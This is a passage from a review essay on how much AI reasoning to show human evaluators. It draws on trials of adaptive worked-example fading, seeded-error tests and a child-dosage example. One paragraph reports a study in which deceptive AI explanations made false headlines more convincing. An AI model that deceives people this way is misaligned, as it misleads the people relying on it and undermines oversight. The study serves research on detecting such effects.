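| The 115 who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI's abstentions made the self-described experts more willing to take advice and seemed to make the others less willing. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.016), although the drop among the others was not significant by itself. Self-described experts also reported less mental burden when the AI had sometimes abstained (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while the others reported the same burden either way.

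When Wolczynski and colleagues sorted participants by the accuracy of their first choices instead of by self-rating, the interaction was no longer significant (p > 0.27). They conclude that people's belief in their own competence matters, rather than the competence itself. That conclusion may be too strong, because a handful of decisions per person is a poor measure of skill, and a noisy measure can hide a real interaction.

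The results don't show which display helps people catch mistakes, because the advice in this experiment was always sound and abstention removes the whole answer rather than some of the steps. But a designer could reasonably measure both tested and self-rated skill, using the test score to decide how many steps someone needs and the self-rating to predict how readily they will take advice. People who rate themselves highly but score low on the test deserve the most attention, because they resist advice and are poorly equipped to tell when it is wrong.

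### Guessing expertise from the wording of queries

A system could infer expertise from how people write, without tests or questions. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* looked for signs of expertise in 1,198 queries to its assistant, 781 from intermediate users and 417 from experts. It counted terms from the product's official glossary, calculated sentence length and reading ease, and had a language model rate the writer's expertise.

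| Average per query | Intermediate users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary terms | 0.104 | 0.194 |
| Words per sentence | 9.66 | 11.0 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 79.3 | 86.0 |
| Language model's rating (0 to 2) | 0.431 | 0.528 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and experts used nearly twice as much jargon. The paper treats this as a sign that the measures can tell the two groups apart, but they would work poorly on any single query. A query can't contain a fraction of a term, so the experts' average of 0.194 jargon terms per query means that at least 80.6 percent of their queries contained no jargon. The same is true of at least 89.6 percent of the intermediate users' queries.

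Suppose no query contains more than one glossary term, and the system calls the writer an expert whenever it finds one. It would flag about 81 queries from experts and about 81 from intermediate users, so about half the flags would be wrong. It would classify about 65 percent of the queries correctly, the same as if it ignored the wording and called everyone intermediate.

Even a tiny difference between averages becomes significant if there are enough queries. With groups of this size, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations is enough for p = 0.001. If each group's values follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages lie d standard deviations apart, the best cut-off puts this share of each group on the correct side:

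share correct = Φ(d ÷ 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. A gap of 0.2 gives 54 percent. To sort 90 percent of people correctly, the averages would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart. Averaging over many queries from the same person helps, but slowly. Even if every query were an independent piece of evidence, 25 of them would raise 54 percent only to 69.

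The second problem is that the signal can reverse, which more data would not fix. None of the 1,198 queries came from novices, and the researchers assumed that novices would use even less jargon than intermediate users. They then watched 13 people answer certification questions with the assistant's help. Novices used the most glossary terms per query (1.97, against 1.60 for intermediate users and 1.22 for experts). Their queries were also about twice as long as those of the other groups, and the language model rated them as the most expert.

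The novices had largely copied the wording of the exam questions, although they were asked not to. A system that relied on these measures would have given them the terse, technical answers meant for experts. Evaluators are in a similar position, because an AI answer and its reasoning trace show them many technical terms that anyone can paste into a follow-up question.

### Solving a problem and finding someone else's mistake

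The first-step method tests whether a person can solve a problem, but an evaluator has to notice when an AI system has failed to solve one. For example, the system might turn 3(x + 2) = 21 into 3x + 2 = 21 and answer x = 19/3.

A good solver can work out that x = 5, see that the AI's answer differs, and reject it without finding the faulty line. So on tasks short enough to redo, people who can solve the problem can also catch a wrong answer, if they bother to redo it. Someone who can't solve the equation but can do the arithmetic can also catch the error by putting 19/3 back into the original equation, which gives 25 instead of 21.

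On longer tasks, redoing the work defeats the purpose of asking an AI, so the evaluator has to read the steps. People who are good at solving these tasks could still be poor at checking answers to them. Fluent solvers skip steps when they write and may also skip them when they read, so they could miss the step that is wrong. They may find it hard to judge a method they would never use themselves. Some mistakes are also omissions that don't appear in any step, as when an answer about savings ignores tax.

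The closest evidence comes from Kalyuga's validation of the verification method, which compared how well students judged given steps with how well they solved problems themselves. Correlations of 0.71 and 0.75 suggest that both tasks draw on much the same knowledge. The underlying skills may be even more closely related, since random error in either test lowers the correlation.

Still, the students had an easier job than most evaluators. They saw one step at a time and knew their only task was to judge it. Most evaluators get the whole reasoning trace at once, it reads fluently, and the last twenty traces they saw may well have been right. A test of problem-solving is therefore a reasonable proxy for the ability to judge a single step, but a poor one for the ability to stay alert over a long trace. Where practical, designers should test error-finding directly.

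### A short test built from seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that a tester places in an answer or trace to see whether evaluators find it. A short test could use 12 AI answers of the kind the evaluator will later judge, each with its full trace. Six are correct. In the other six, the tester changes one step and carries the mistake through to the final answer, as in the equation above. Where possible, the mistakes should copy real failures of the AI system, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

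The evaluator knows that some answers are wrong, but not how many. He or she has 20 seconds to accept or reject each one, and has to click on the first faulty step when rejecting it. A seeded error counts as caught only if the click is on the right step, so vague suspicion earns nothing. The score is

score = share of seeded errors caught − share of correct answers rejected

Someone who catches five of the six errors and rejects one of the six correct answers scores 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. Someone who accepts everything scores 0, and someone who rejects everything scores at most 0, even if they click on every faulty step. Because these two people can have the same total, the tester should also look at the two shares separately. A low share of errors caught suggests overreliance, and a high share of correct answers rejected suggests underreliance.

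A test of 12 answers doesn't measure expertise precisely. Suppose an evaluator would, in the long run, catch 70 percent of errors and reject 20 percent of correct answers, for a true score of 0.5. The standard error on 12 answers is about 0.25, so a result anywhere between 0 and 1 would be unsurprising. With 40 answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.14. At best, a 12-answer test can identify people at the extremes. If mistaking a novice for an expert is the worse error, as in the invented example, the system should show everyone else the fuller display.

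An evaluator who scores high at finding errors when every step is visible might miss the same errors when the display omits some steps.

### Keeping the estimate current

Expertise on a narrow task can change quickly. Kalyuga describes a study by Leahy and Sweller in which primary-school pupils learned to read a bus timetable. At first, they learned better by studying examples than by imagining the procedure, but two weeks later, when they knew more, the reverse was true. Evaluators may learn more slowly if nobody tells them which of their judgments were right. An old test can also become useless if a new AI model makes different kinds of mistakes, even if the evaluator's knowledge hasn't changed.

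People's behaviour can change while their expertise stays the same. In Wolczynski and colleagues' abstention experiment, which lasted about 15 minutes, some self-described experts got advice every time. Among those whose own first choice had been poor, acceptance of the advice fell from 56.7 to 41.4 percent during the session, though this could be chance (p = 0.082). A system that treated falling acceptance as a sign of growing expertise would show less reasoning to people who were only tired of advice.

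Most evaluators also work in more than one domain and need a separate expertise estimate for each. The assistant in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* had to identify which part of the product a query was about before looking up the user's level. It picked a correct domain for 82.2 percent of queries, judged against rough labels. For the rest, it could have looked up the wrong level even if every level on file was accurate.

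Testing also takes working time. Twelve answers at 20 seconds each take four minutes, so testing five domains would take 20 minutes. In the tutoring experiment, a written reason added 4.4 seconds per item for the tutors. At that rate, a four-minute test saves time only after 55 items, and only for evaluators who are shown less reasoning as a result.

An employer could instead mix seeded errors into the ordinary work. If one answer in 20 is seeded and an evaluator judges 100 a day, it takes eight working days to collect 40 results, and by then the earliest may be out of date. Seeding more answers would speed this up, but evaluators would spend more time on answers that nobody needs. Someone also has to remove every seeded answer before anyone acts on it and keep writing new ones, because evaluators will start to recognize the old ones.

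## How teachers fade worked examples, and what the trials found

Fading lets a teacher measure expertise without stopping the lesson for a test. Students first study a complete worked example and then get new ones with more and more steps missing, until they solve a whole problem alone. Each gap gives the student practice and shows the teacher what the student can do. Several research teams have used students' answers to decide how quickly to remove steps.

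### Fading a three-step problem

Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) taught high-school students to solve problems like this one. Two loudspeakers are connected in parallel to a 6-volt battery. One has a resistance of 16 ohms and the other 8 ohms. What is the total resistance of the circuit? The solution takes three steps:

1. Divide the voltage by each resistance to get the current through each speaker. That gives 6 ÷ 16 = 0.375 amperes and 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 amperes.
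2. Add the two currents to get 1.125 amperes.
3. Divide the voltage by the total current, so the resistance is 6 ÷ 1.125, or about 5.33 ohms.

A student new to circuits first sees a problem with all three steps worked out. The second problem has different numbers and leaves one step for the student, the third leaves two, and the fourth gives only the question. Teachers can start by removing the last step (backward fading) or the first (forward fading).

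| Problem | What the student solves in backward fading | What the student solves in forward fading |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second | Step 3 | Step 1 |
| Third | Steps 2 and 3 | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Fourth | All three steps | All three steps |

The method goes back to *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000). Researchers already knew that beginners learn well from a combination of examples and problems. But in *From Example Study to Problem Solving*, the same researchers point out that the usual combinations were static and did not lead students from studying solutions to producing them. To help students make that transition, they proposed examples that become less and less complete.

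### Why the student has to write the missing step

Deleting a step helps only if the student has to write it and then finds out whether it is right. Suppose a student believes that resistances in parallel add up, which would make the answer 24 ohms. They could read the complete solution above without noticing the conflict. If they have to supply step 3 themselves, they may write 24 and learn from the correction that their rule is wrong. Reisslein and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that students form rules as they study, and that attempts with feedback let them confirm the good rules and repair the bad ones.

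In their program, students had one attempt at each missing step. The program confirmed the answer or showed the correct one before the student went on. This kept mistakes from spreading, because a student who added the currents wrongly still started step 3 from the right total.

A later study in a university logic course supports having students actively work on examples. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (Tithi, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of worked example on 155 undergraduates. Students who filled in missing rules, or who corrected mistakes planted in a proof, did significantly better on later problems than students who only read complete proofs. Filling in rules helped the students who started with little knowledge.

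### Which step to remove first

Reisslein and colleagues chose backward fading because earlier studies had generally found that it produced better learning. But Reisslein and Ozogul (2020) report that engineering freshmen learning circuit analysis scored higher on near transfer (new problems much like the ones they had practised) after forward fading than after backward fading.

One possible reason is that the direction determines which steps students practise most. Over the four problems in the table, backward fading gives a student three attempts at step 3 and one at step 1, and forward fading does the reverse. Forward fading should therefore work better when the first step is hard, and backward fading when the last step is, so neither would be better in general.

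The freshmen who solved every step from the start also did better than those with backward fading. Perhaps they already knew enough not to need the worked steps. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about which direction of fading works best for real beginners.

### How fast to remove steps

A teacher must also decide how quickly to remove steps. *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning* (Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein, 2007) compared three paces. Slow fading removed one step every two problems, fast fading removed one every problem, and a third group went straight to solving whole problems. The researchers also used a pre-test to sort the students into three levels of prior knowledge.

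Retention was tested with problems of the kind the students had practised. Students with little prior knowledge scored higher on these after slow fading than after fast fading or no fading, while students with much prior knowledge scored lower after slow fading than after either alternative. The pace made no significant difference for students in between.

That middle group was probably large. The researchers set the cutoffs one standard deviation above and below the average pre-test score, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 68 percent of students fell between them. For retention, at least, matching the pace to the student would then help only about a third of the class, and the rest could have had any of the three paces.

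All of these schedules fix in advance when each step will disappear. A teacher can give different students different schedules, as Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein recommend, but a student who turns out to be struggling will still lose the next step at the scheduled time. In adaptive fading, when each step disappears depends on the student's answers.

### The electrical-circuit trial

In a 2006 experiment, Reisslein and colleagues compared adaptive with fixed fading. They randomly assigned 65 freshmen at a high school in Phoenix, Arizona, to one of two versions of the program. The students were 14.6 years old on average and had no prior knowledge of the subject. Both versions had at most eight problems and limited practice to 20 minutes.

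In the fixed version, the first two problems were complete examples. The next two left out step 3, the two after that left out steps 2 and 3, and the last two left out every step.

The adaptive version also started with a complete example, then left out step 3 of the second problem. Students who solved all the missing steps of a problem had one more to solve in the next. Students who got a step wrong saw that step and all earlier ones worked out in the next problem. For example, if a student got step 2 wrong in a problem with steps 2 and 3 missing, the next problem showed steps 1 and 2 and asked only for step 3. If the student solved it, the following problem left out steps 2 and 3 again.

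Afterwards, everyone solved six problems on paper without help. Three were like those in the program and measured retention. The other three used the same principles in a different order and measured transfer. In one of these, a 10-ohm bulb and a 20-ohm bulb are wired in parallel, a current of 0.5 amperes flows through the 10-ohm bulb, and the student must find the total current. The student has to work back from that current to the voltage, 5 volts, then find the current through the 20-ohm bulb, 0.25 amperes, and add the two currents.

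| Average per student | Adaptive fading | Fixed fading | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention score, out of 100 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 0.007 |
| Transfer score, out of 100 | 20.2 | 6.9 | 0.004 |
| Practice time | 16 min 20 s | 18 min 10 s | 0.025 |
| Worked steps seen | 9.6 | 12.0 | 0.001 |
| Steps attempted | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.518 |

The adaptive group learned more in less practice time. The effect sizes were f = 0.36 for retention and f = 0.38 for transfer, on a scale where 0.25 is medium and 0.40 is large. For two groups of equal size, f is half of d, so both effects are between d = 0.7 and d = 0.8, the measure used in the meta-analysis of expertise reversal.

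The transfer result is less impressive than its effect size suggests. The two groups scored 20.2 and 6.9 out of 100 on three problems, equivalent to about 0.6 and 0.2 of a problem. Most students in both groups could not do these problems. The sample was also too small to reliably detect any but large effects, and such studies tend to overstate the effects they find.

On retention, only the students with lower grades benefited, averaging 94.6 with adaptive fading and 77.1 with fixed fading. Students with higher grades scored about the same either way. Reisslein and colleagues think these students had no room to improve on such easy problems. On the harder transfer problems, the researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on grades.

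This trial had no yoked control, unlike Kalyuga and Sweller's algebra experiment, so it doesn't show that matching each student's progress caused the gain. The adaptive students also started solving steps one problem earlier, and perhaps a quicker schedule for everyone would have worked as well. The study of three paces makes this less likely, because the fixed group lost one worked step every two problems, the slow pace that best suited students with little prior knowledge. The adaptive version seems to have beaten a sensible uniform schedule, which is the comparison a designer of tailored displays needs.

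### Adaptive fading inside a good tutor

In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues added faded examples to a Cognitive Tutor, teaching software that gives feedback and hints on every step and chooses problems to suit the student. They were responding to sceptics who argue that worked examples look effective only because researchers compare them with leaving students to struggle alone. In their first experiment, students with faded examples learned about as much as students with the standard tutor, but in less time.

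Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2008), in *Are worked examples and tutored problem solving synergistic forms of support?*, then tested whether adaptive fading would also improve learning. They ran one experiment in a laboratory and one in a classroom, each comparing three versions of a geometry tutor. In the standard version, students solved every step and named the reason for it, such as a theorem about angles. The second version started with worked steps and removed them on a fixed schedule. The third removed them according to how well each student did on both answers and reasons. Students had to supply reasons even for the worked steps, so they could not just read them.

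A Cognitive Tutor tracks progress with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which keeps a running estimate of the probability p that a student has mastered a skill. Let g be the chance that a student who lacks the skill gets a step right by guessing, and s the chance that a student who has it slips. After a right answer, the new estimate is

p(mastered | right) = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

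and after a wrong one it is

p(mastered | wrong) = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The tutor then raises the estimate slightly, because the student may have learned something from the step. With g = 0.3, s = 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0.5, a right answer raises p to 0.75 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.125. A second right answer would raise it from 0.75 to 0.9. The rule in the circuit trial was based only on the latest problem, so one slip in arithmetic could bring a worked step back. Knowledge tracing also uses the student's earlier answers.

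Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues, in *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, list the results of both experiments.

| | Laboratory | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 in Germany, grades 9 and 10 | 51 in Pennsylvania, grade 10 |
| Topic and time | Circles, 2 hours | Angles, 5 hours |
| Comparison listed | Adaptive fading against the other two versions combined | Adaptive fading against the standard tutor |
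| Test straight after | Adaptive better on transfer (η² = 0.09) | No effect listed |
| Delayed test | Adaptive better on transfer (η² = 0.08) | Adaptive better (d = 0.96) |

η² is the share of the variation in scores that the difference between versions explains, here 9 and 8 percent. The advantage appeared on both the first and second tests in the laboratory, but only on the delayed test in the classroom.

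The classroom effect looks very large, but the estimate is imprecise because the t-test compared only 22 students (20 degrees of freedom). The true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the reported value.

Salden and colleagues conclude that adaptive fading led to the highest transfer on delayed tests. The listed figures support adapting the pace less strongly than this conclusion suggests, because neither comparison tested adaptive fading against fixed fading alone. The laboratory comparison combined the fixed-fading and standard-tutor groups, and the classroom comparison left out fixed fading. Either result could appear if worked examples helped and the adaptive schedule added little.

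Other experiments from the same project suggest that fixed fading alone adds little to what students learn from a good tutor. Four laboratory experiments, with between 30 and 62 students each, compared faded examples with solving every step. Only one found better learning with faded examples, on conceptual questions. The two in Germany found that faded examples saved time, and the two in Pennsylvania found no difference in either learning or time. So if the adaptive versions improved transfer, the adaptation probably contributed. An experiment that directly compared adaptive and fixed fading, with a few hundred students, would give stronger evidence.

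### Whether the system or the learner should adjust the help

A program can also let students decide when they need help, for example with a hint button. Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?*, a meta-analysis of simulations in higher education, such as practice cases for medical students. They found 217 studies, about 85 percent of them in medical education, and could tell who controlled the help in 143 of the 217.

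| Who adjusted the help | Average effect (g) | Standard error | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (same help for all) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 100 |
| The system | 0.98 | 0.20 | 25 |
| The learner | 0.75 | 0.15 | 12 |
| Both | 1.10 | 0.55 | 6 |

The effect size g is nearly the same as d. Here it measures how much students learned from a simulation compared with a baseline, such as their own earlier score or a group that did not use one, so the benefit of adjusting the help is the difference between two rows. The effect for system control is only 0.06 larger than for uniform help, which is small relative to the standard errors, and none of the differences between these rows was significant.

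The comparison is also indirect, because each row draws on different studies. Researchers who built adaptive simulations may have taught different skills or used harder tests than researchers who gave every student the same help. The circuit trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to two versions of one program. The meta-analysis covers far more students, but its evidence on this question is weaker.

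When everyone did the tasks in the same order, learners with little prior knowledge gained least when they controlled the help themselves (g = 0.27), while learners with much prior knowledge gained most that way (g = 1.33). This fits Kalyuga's view that only people who know a subject can choose their help well, but each figure comes from only two studies. When the system adjusted the help, the average gains were 0.92 for learners with little prior knowledge and 1.02 for those with much.

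Chernikova and colleagues searched for studies only up to December 2020, before there were tutors based on large language models. They hope AI will make adaptation more precise, but warn that even a system that assesses learners with 80 to 90 percent accuracy will give some of them the wrong help.

### AI tutors that raise and withdraw help

Conventional fading starts with a full solution and removes steps. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an AI tutor that instead starts with a light hint and adds help only when the learner doesn't use the hint. Learners wrote three short Python programs that each depended on a few decisions, such as whether a bus-fare calculator should apply a surcharge before or after a discount.

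When a learner asks for help, the tutor first names the decision and points to where the answer can be found. If that doesn't work, it adds a specific hint. If the hint fails too, it works through a similar but smaller problem. As a last resort, it makes that one decision for the learner and moves on. As soon as the learner uses any of this help, the tutor returns to the lightest kind.

The researchers compared it with a tutor that answered or wrote code on request and a tutor that only asked questions. All three used the same language model. Each of the 131 adults in the analysis worked with all three, one per task.

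| | Adaptive tutor | Tutor that answers | Tutor that only asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Sessions in which the tutor wrote code or a plan into the learner's workspace | 48.1% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| Sessions that ended with the tutor giving away the full answer | 6.1% | 59.5% | 16.0% |

Learners put about as much effort into the task with the adaptive tutor as with the tutor that only asked questions, and were less frustrated. The adaptive tutor wrote a lot of code for them, but mostly in pieces, after they had dealt with the decisions behind it.

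A program that teaches circuits can check whether a student wrote 5.33, but it is harder to tell from a chat when someone no longer needs help. The adaptive tutor reduced its help 551 times, and the researchers examined 515 of these cases. The learner had answered the tutor's question in only 282 of them. Many learners instead pasted in a revised plan or program, and some wrote that everything was fine.

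Hou and colleagues counted a reduction as a mistake if the tutor later had to make a decision that was still open at that point. Reductions were no safer after long answers than after short ones. After a learner explained a decision in full, the tutor later had to make 30.3 percent of the open decisions, compared with 20.4 percent after a bare claim to be done. Relevance mattered more than length. The rate was 28.8 percent when the message was about the decision at hand and 40.3 percent when it wasn't, a difference of 11.5 points (95 percent interval 2.1 to 22.4). A system that judges expertise by how much someone writes would therefore be using the wrong signal.

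The experiment doesn't show whether people learned more. It had no later test without the tutor, and the analysis left out 31 of the 162 people who started, nearly all because they did not finish the three tasks. It measured effort and frustration, whereas the circuit trial and the geometry experiments measured what students could do afterwards.

Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, did include a later test. In their study, 113 students on a university logic course practised on whole problems and two kinds of example. One kind left out the rules that justified each line of a proof, and the other contained mistakes to correct. One version of the software chose among them at random. A second used knowledge tracing to estimate each student's mastery, then gave the partly completed example if mastery was low and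 the one with mistakes if it was high. A third followed a policy that a reinforcement-learning program had derived from earlier students' data.

On the final test, which scored accuracy, speed and proof length together, students averaged 65.7 out of 100 with random choice, 72.3 with knowledge tracing (p = 0.005) and 72.5 with the learned policy (p = 0.002). Accuracy alone did not differ significantly between the groups (72.1, 74.8 and 74.7 percent). The clearest gain on a single measure was in speed. Students in the knowledge-tracing group took 10.8 minutes per problem, compared with 11.8 for the random group.

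The two adaptive versions may have worked for different reasons. Knowledge tracing gave students nearly the same mixture of tasks as random choice did, so its advantage probably came from matching tasks to students. The learned policy changed the mixture. Partly completed examples made up 60.4 percent of its tasks, compared with 27.0 percent in the random group, and examples with mistakes made up 4.2 percent, compared with 33.4 percent. Giving every student more partly completed examples, without adapting to individuals, might have worked just as well.

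### What the students had to do afterwards

The circuit trial is the best evidence here for adaptive fading, and the geometry experiments also support it, but less certainly. In both cases, the benefit was that students later solved problems better on their own. The worked steps in their practice examples were all correct, and they were not tested on judging someone else's solution.

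## How to turn fading into a display rule for AI reasoning

In the teaching trials, students had to write the steps that were removed from the page. A display of AI reasoning can ask the evaluator to supply a removed step, or it can simply leave the step out. People call both designs fading, but only the first matches what the trials tested. The two designs also work very differently when one of the model's steps is wrong.

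### Supplying a step or skipping it

Suppose a nurse uses an AI system to work out how much syrup to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The prescription is for 15 mg of the drug per kilogram, and the label on the bottle gives the strength as 120 mg per 5 mL. The model reasons in three steps:

1. Multiply the weight by the dose per kilogram: 20 × 15 = 300 mg.
2. Convert the strength on the label: 120 ÷ 5 = 24 mg/mL.
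3. Divide the dose by the strength: 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5 mL.

In a fill-in display, the nurse supplies the missing steps before she sees the model's version. With steps 2 and 3 missing, she sees 300 mg, writes 24 mg/mL and 12.5 mL, and then compares her figures with the model's. The model's answer has to stay hidden until she has finished, because otherwise she could work backwards from 12.5 mL.

A collapsed display hides or omits the same two steps. The nurse sees 300 mg and the answer, 12.5 mL, and can accept it without calculating anything.

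The students in the circuit trial attempted each missing step and got feedback on it, much as they would with the fill-in display. That evidence doesn't extend to collapsed steps. The closest teaching evidence for collapsing is the research on expertise reversal, such as the Shakespeare study, in which knowledgeable readers did better without the notes.

The designs also differ in how much work they give experts. Removing more steps leaves an expert less to read in a collapsed display but more to calculate in a fill-in display, until she is solving the whole problem alone before she sees the answer. Teachers want that result because they want students to be able to work alone. An employer who introduced an AI system to save time probably doesn't, unless a second, independent calculation is worth the time, as it may be for a child's medicine.

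### What each design reveals when the model misreads the label

Now suppose the model misreads the label as 120 mg per mL. Step 1 is still right, but step 2 now gives a strength of 120 mg/mL and step 3 gives 300 ÷ 120 = 2.5 mL. That much syrup contains only 60 mg of the drug, a fifth of the prescribed dose.

The table shows what happens at each display level if the system removes the last steps first. The nurse has the bottle in front of her and makes no mistakes of her own.

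| Model's steps still visible | Fill-in display | Collapsed display |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | She sees 300 mg, 120 mg/mL and 2.5 mL | She sees 300 mg, 120 mg/mL and 2.5 mL |
| 1 and 2 | She sees 300 mg and 120 mg/mL and calculates 2.5 mL, which matches the model's answer | She sees 300 mg, 120 mg/mL and the answer, 2.5 mL |
| 1 | She sees 300 mg and writes 24 mg/mL and 12.5 mL, which conflict with the model's figures | She sees 300 mg and the answer, 2.5 mL |
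| None | She writes 300 mg, 24 mg/mL and 12.5 mL, and the last two conflict with the model's figures | She sees the answer, 2.5 mL |

As the collapsed display gets shorter, the misread strength disappears from the screen. An experienced nurse might still find 2.5 mL suspiciously small, or divide 300 by 2.5 to recover the strength the model used, but nothing prompts her to. Shortening the fill-in display instead makes her calculation more independent of the model's.

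The exception is the fill-in display that removes only step 3. The nurse divides 300 by 120 correctly and gets the same wrong answer as the model. She has checked the arithmetic but not the label, and the match may make her more confident than if she had calculated nothing. Removing the last step first suited students in the circuit trial because every step they built on was correct, but it is a poor starting point for AI answers, whose earlier steps may be wrong.

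A designer who can ask for only one step should ask for the one that is easy to get wrong and uses information from outside the trace. In this example, that step is finding the strength of the syrup. The other steps are multiplication and division, which a calculator can check.

Collapsed displays should likewise drop calculations before inputs. A single line that reads "20 kg, 15 mg/kg, 120 mg per mL: give 2.5 mL" is nearly as short as the answer alone, and it keeps the misreading on the screen. Simkute's doctoral thesis on AI explanations for professionals, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), cites research in which experts analysed information less well and monitored automation less effectively when a system left supporting information out of its output.

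Asking the nurse for the strength doesn't guarantee that she will catch the model's mistake, because she may misread the label too. If she misreads one label in 20 and the model misreads one in 50, and their errors are independent, both will misread the same label about once in 1,000. In practice it will happen more often, because a smudged or badly worded label is hard for both of them. The nurse will also disagree with a correct model about once in 20 labels because she has misread the label herself. When the two readings differ, the display should therefore ask her to check the bottle again rather than choose between the figures.

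### Learning from an example that contains a mistake

Teachers sometimes deliberately give students faulty solutions, called erroneous examples. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. Students learned slightly more from the erroneous examples (g = 0.136), which means the average student who studied them would outscore about 55 percent of the comparison group.

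The benefit was larger when the lesson explained the error or prompted students to explain it themselves. Teachers can explain an error they planted, but an evaluator is looking for errors that nobody has found yet, so only the prompt is much use to them. A prompt such as "Which words on the label give this strength?" works for both right and wrong steps. The meta-analysis measured learning, so it is a reason to try such prompts but doesn't show that they help people catch errors.

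*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when an explanation is wrong and nobody points it out. The researchers asked 160 online participants, 40 in each of four groups, to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Three of the groups saw the correct style for each building, supplied by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers had the model add an explanation that fitted the style for one of these groups, and for another, an explanation that described a different style but mentioned features visible in the photograph.

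Participants sorted 12 buildings with this help and then six more without it. At the end, they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness.

| Help with the first 12 buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Verdict | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
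| Verdict and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Verdict and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The verdicts were always right, so every mistake the last three groups made with help was underreliance. People given wrong explanations rejected 14.0 percent of the verdicts, while people given correct explanations rejected 7.5 percent (p = 0.021). Those given wrong explanations also described the styles less accurately than those who had seen only the verdict (p = 0.046), so the explanations apparently gave them some false ideas. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, a term from memory studies in which false information about an event distorts what people remember of it.

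The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. Accuracy without help was lower after wrong explanations than after correct ones, but not significantly (p = 0.085), and it was nearly the same as after the verdict alone. The descriptions from people who had read wrong explanations were also not significantly worse than those from people who had read correct ones (p = 0.104).

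Still, the people given wrong explanations could have checked them against a correct list of each style's features, which they could open with a button next to each building. That is a reason to make the nurse write down the strength instead of trusting her to look at the label because it is there.

The dose example has a similar problem. Suppose the model never reads the label, states that children's syrups contain 24 mg/mL, and arrives at 12.5 mL. The nurse is right to accept the answer, but she may assume the same strength for the next bottle, where it is wrong. A rule based only on whether she accepted or rejected each answer would count this as a success and might shorten her display.

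An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged news headlines after reading an AI system's feedback. In the study's statistical model, false labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71, and deceptive explanations raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). Belief in true headlines fell by 1.72 with false labels and by a further 0.72 with deceptive explanations. These explanations argued for conclusions the researchers knew to be false, so they may have been more persuasive than explanations of ordinary mistakes. Still, designers can't assume that showing a novice every step is always the cautious choice.

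A possible mistake in the trace also makes the usual measure of progress unreliable. A program that teaches circuits can compare the student's step with the right answer, but a program that displays AI reasoning usually has only the model's step. When the model misreads a label, one nurse might write the same wrong concentration, 120 mg/mL, while another writes the correct 24 mg/mL. If the system treated agreement as skill, it would shorten the first nurse's display and lengthen the second's. It can safely judge skill only from answers that someone has checked independently, such as seeded errors.

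### Proposals for adapting how much evaluators see and do

Simkute, Surana and colleagues (2022) proposed intermittent explanations in *XAI for learning*. These require the user's attention in some cases and are unobtrusive in others. In her thesis, Simkute says explanations should require engagement when the stakes are high, the task or system is new, the case is rare or unusually informative, or a novice wants to learn. They should not require it when time is short or the task is routine and easy.

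The thesis also recommends that explanations require less engagement as people gain expertise. The system would give each user a "score of understanding" that accounts for how well both the person and the AI perform, and use it to decide how much effort to require. Simkute gives no formula for the score and did not test it. The proposal draws on earlier research, including studies in which professionals found explanations redundant when they repeated what they already knew.

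An urgent dose for a sick child fits both of Simkute's lists because the stakes are high and time is short. Simkute reserves the explanations that slow people down for high-risk cases without time pressure, so the nurse wouldn't get them, even though a mistake could seriously harm the child. Leaving them out may be right if a delay is also dangerous. But reading the strength off a bottle takes only seconds, so a designer could keep that check and drop the rest.

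People can dislike being asked for effort. Simkute describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to request the explanation, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked using them. The design in which people decided first is the closest to a fill-in display.

The proposal for coding tools in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* has more evidence behind it, at least for the part before any fading. In the experiment, 78 novice programmers had 90 minutes to build an application for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI. A second could insert the AI's code with one click. A third had to explain how each block of code worked, and could insert it only if another language model graded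 the explanation at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

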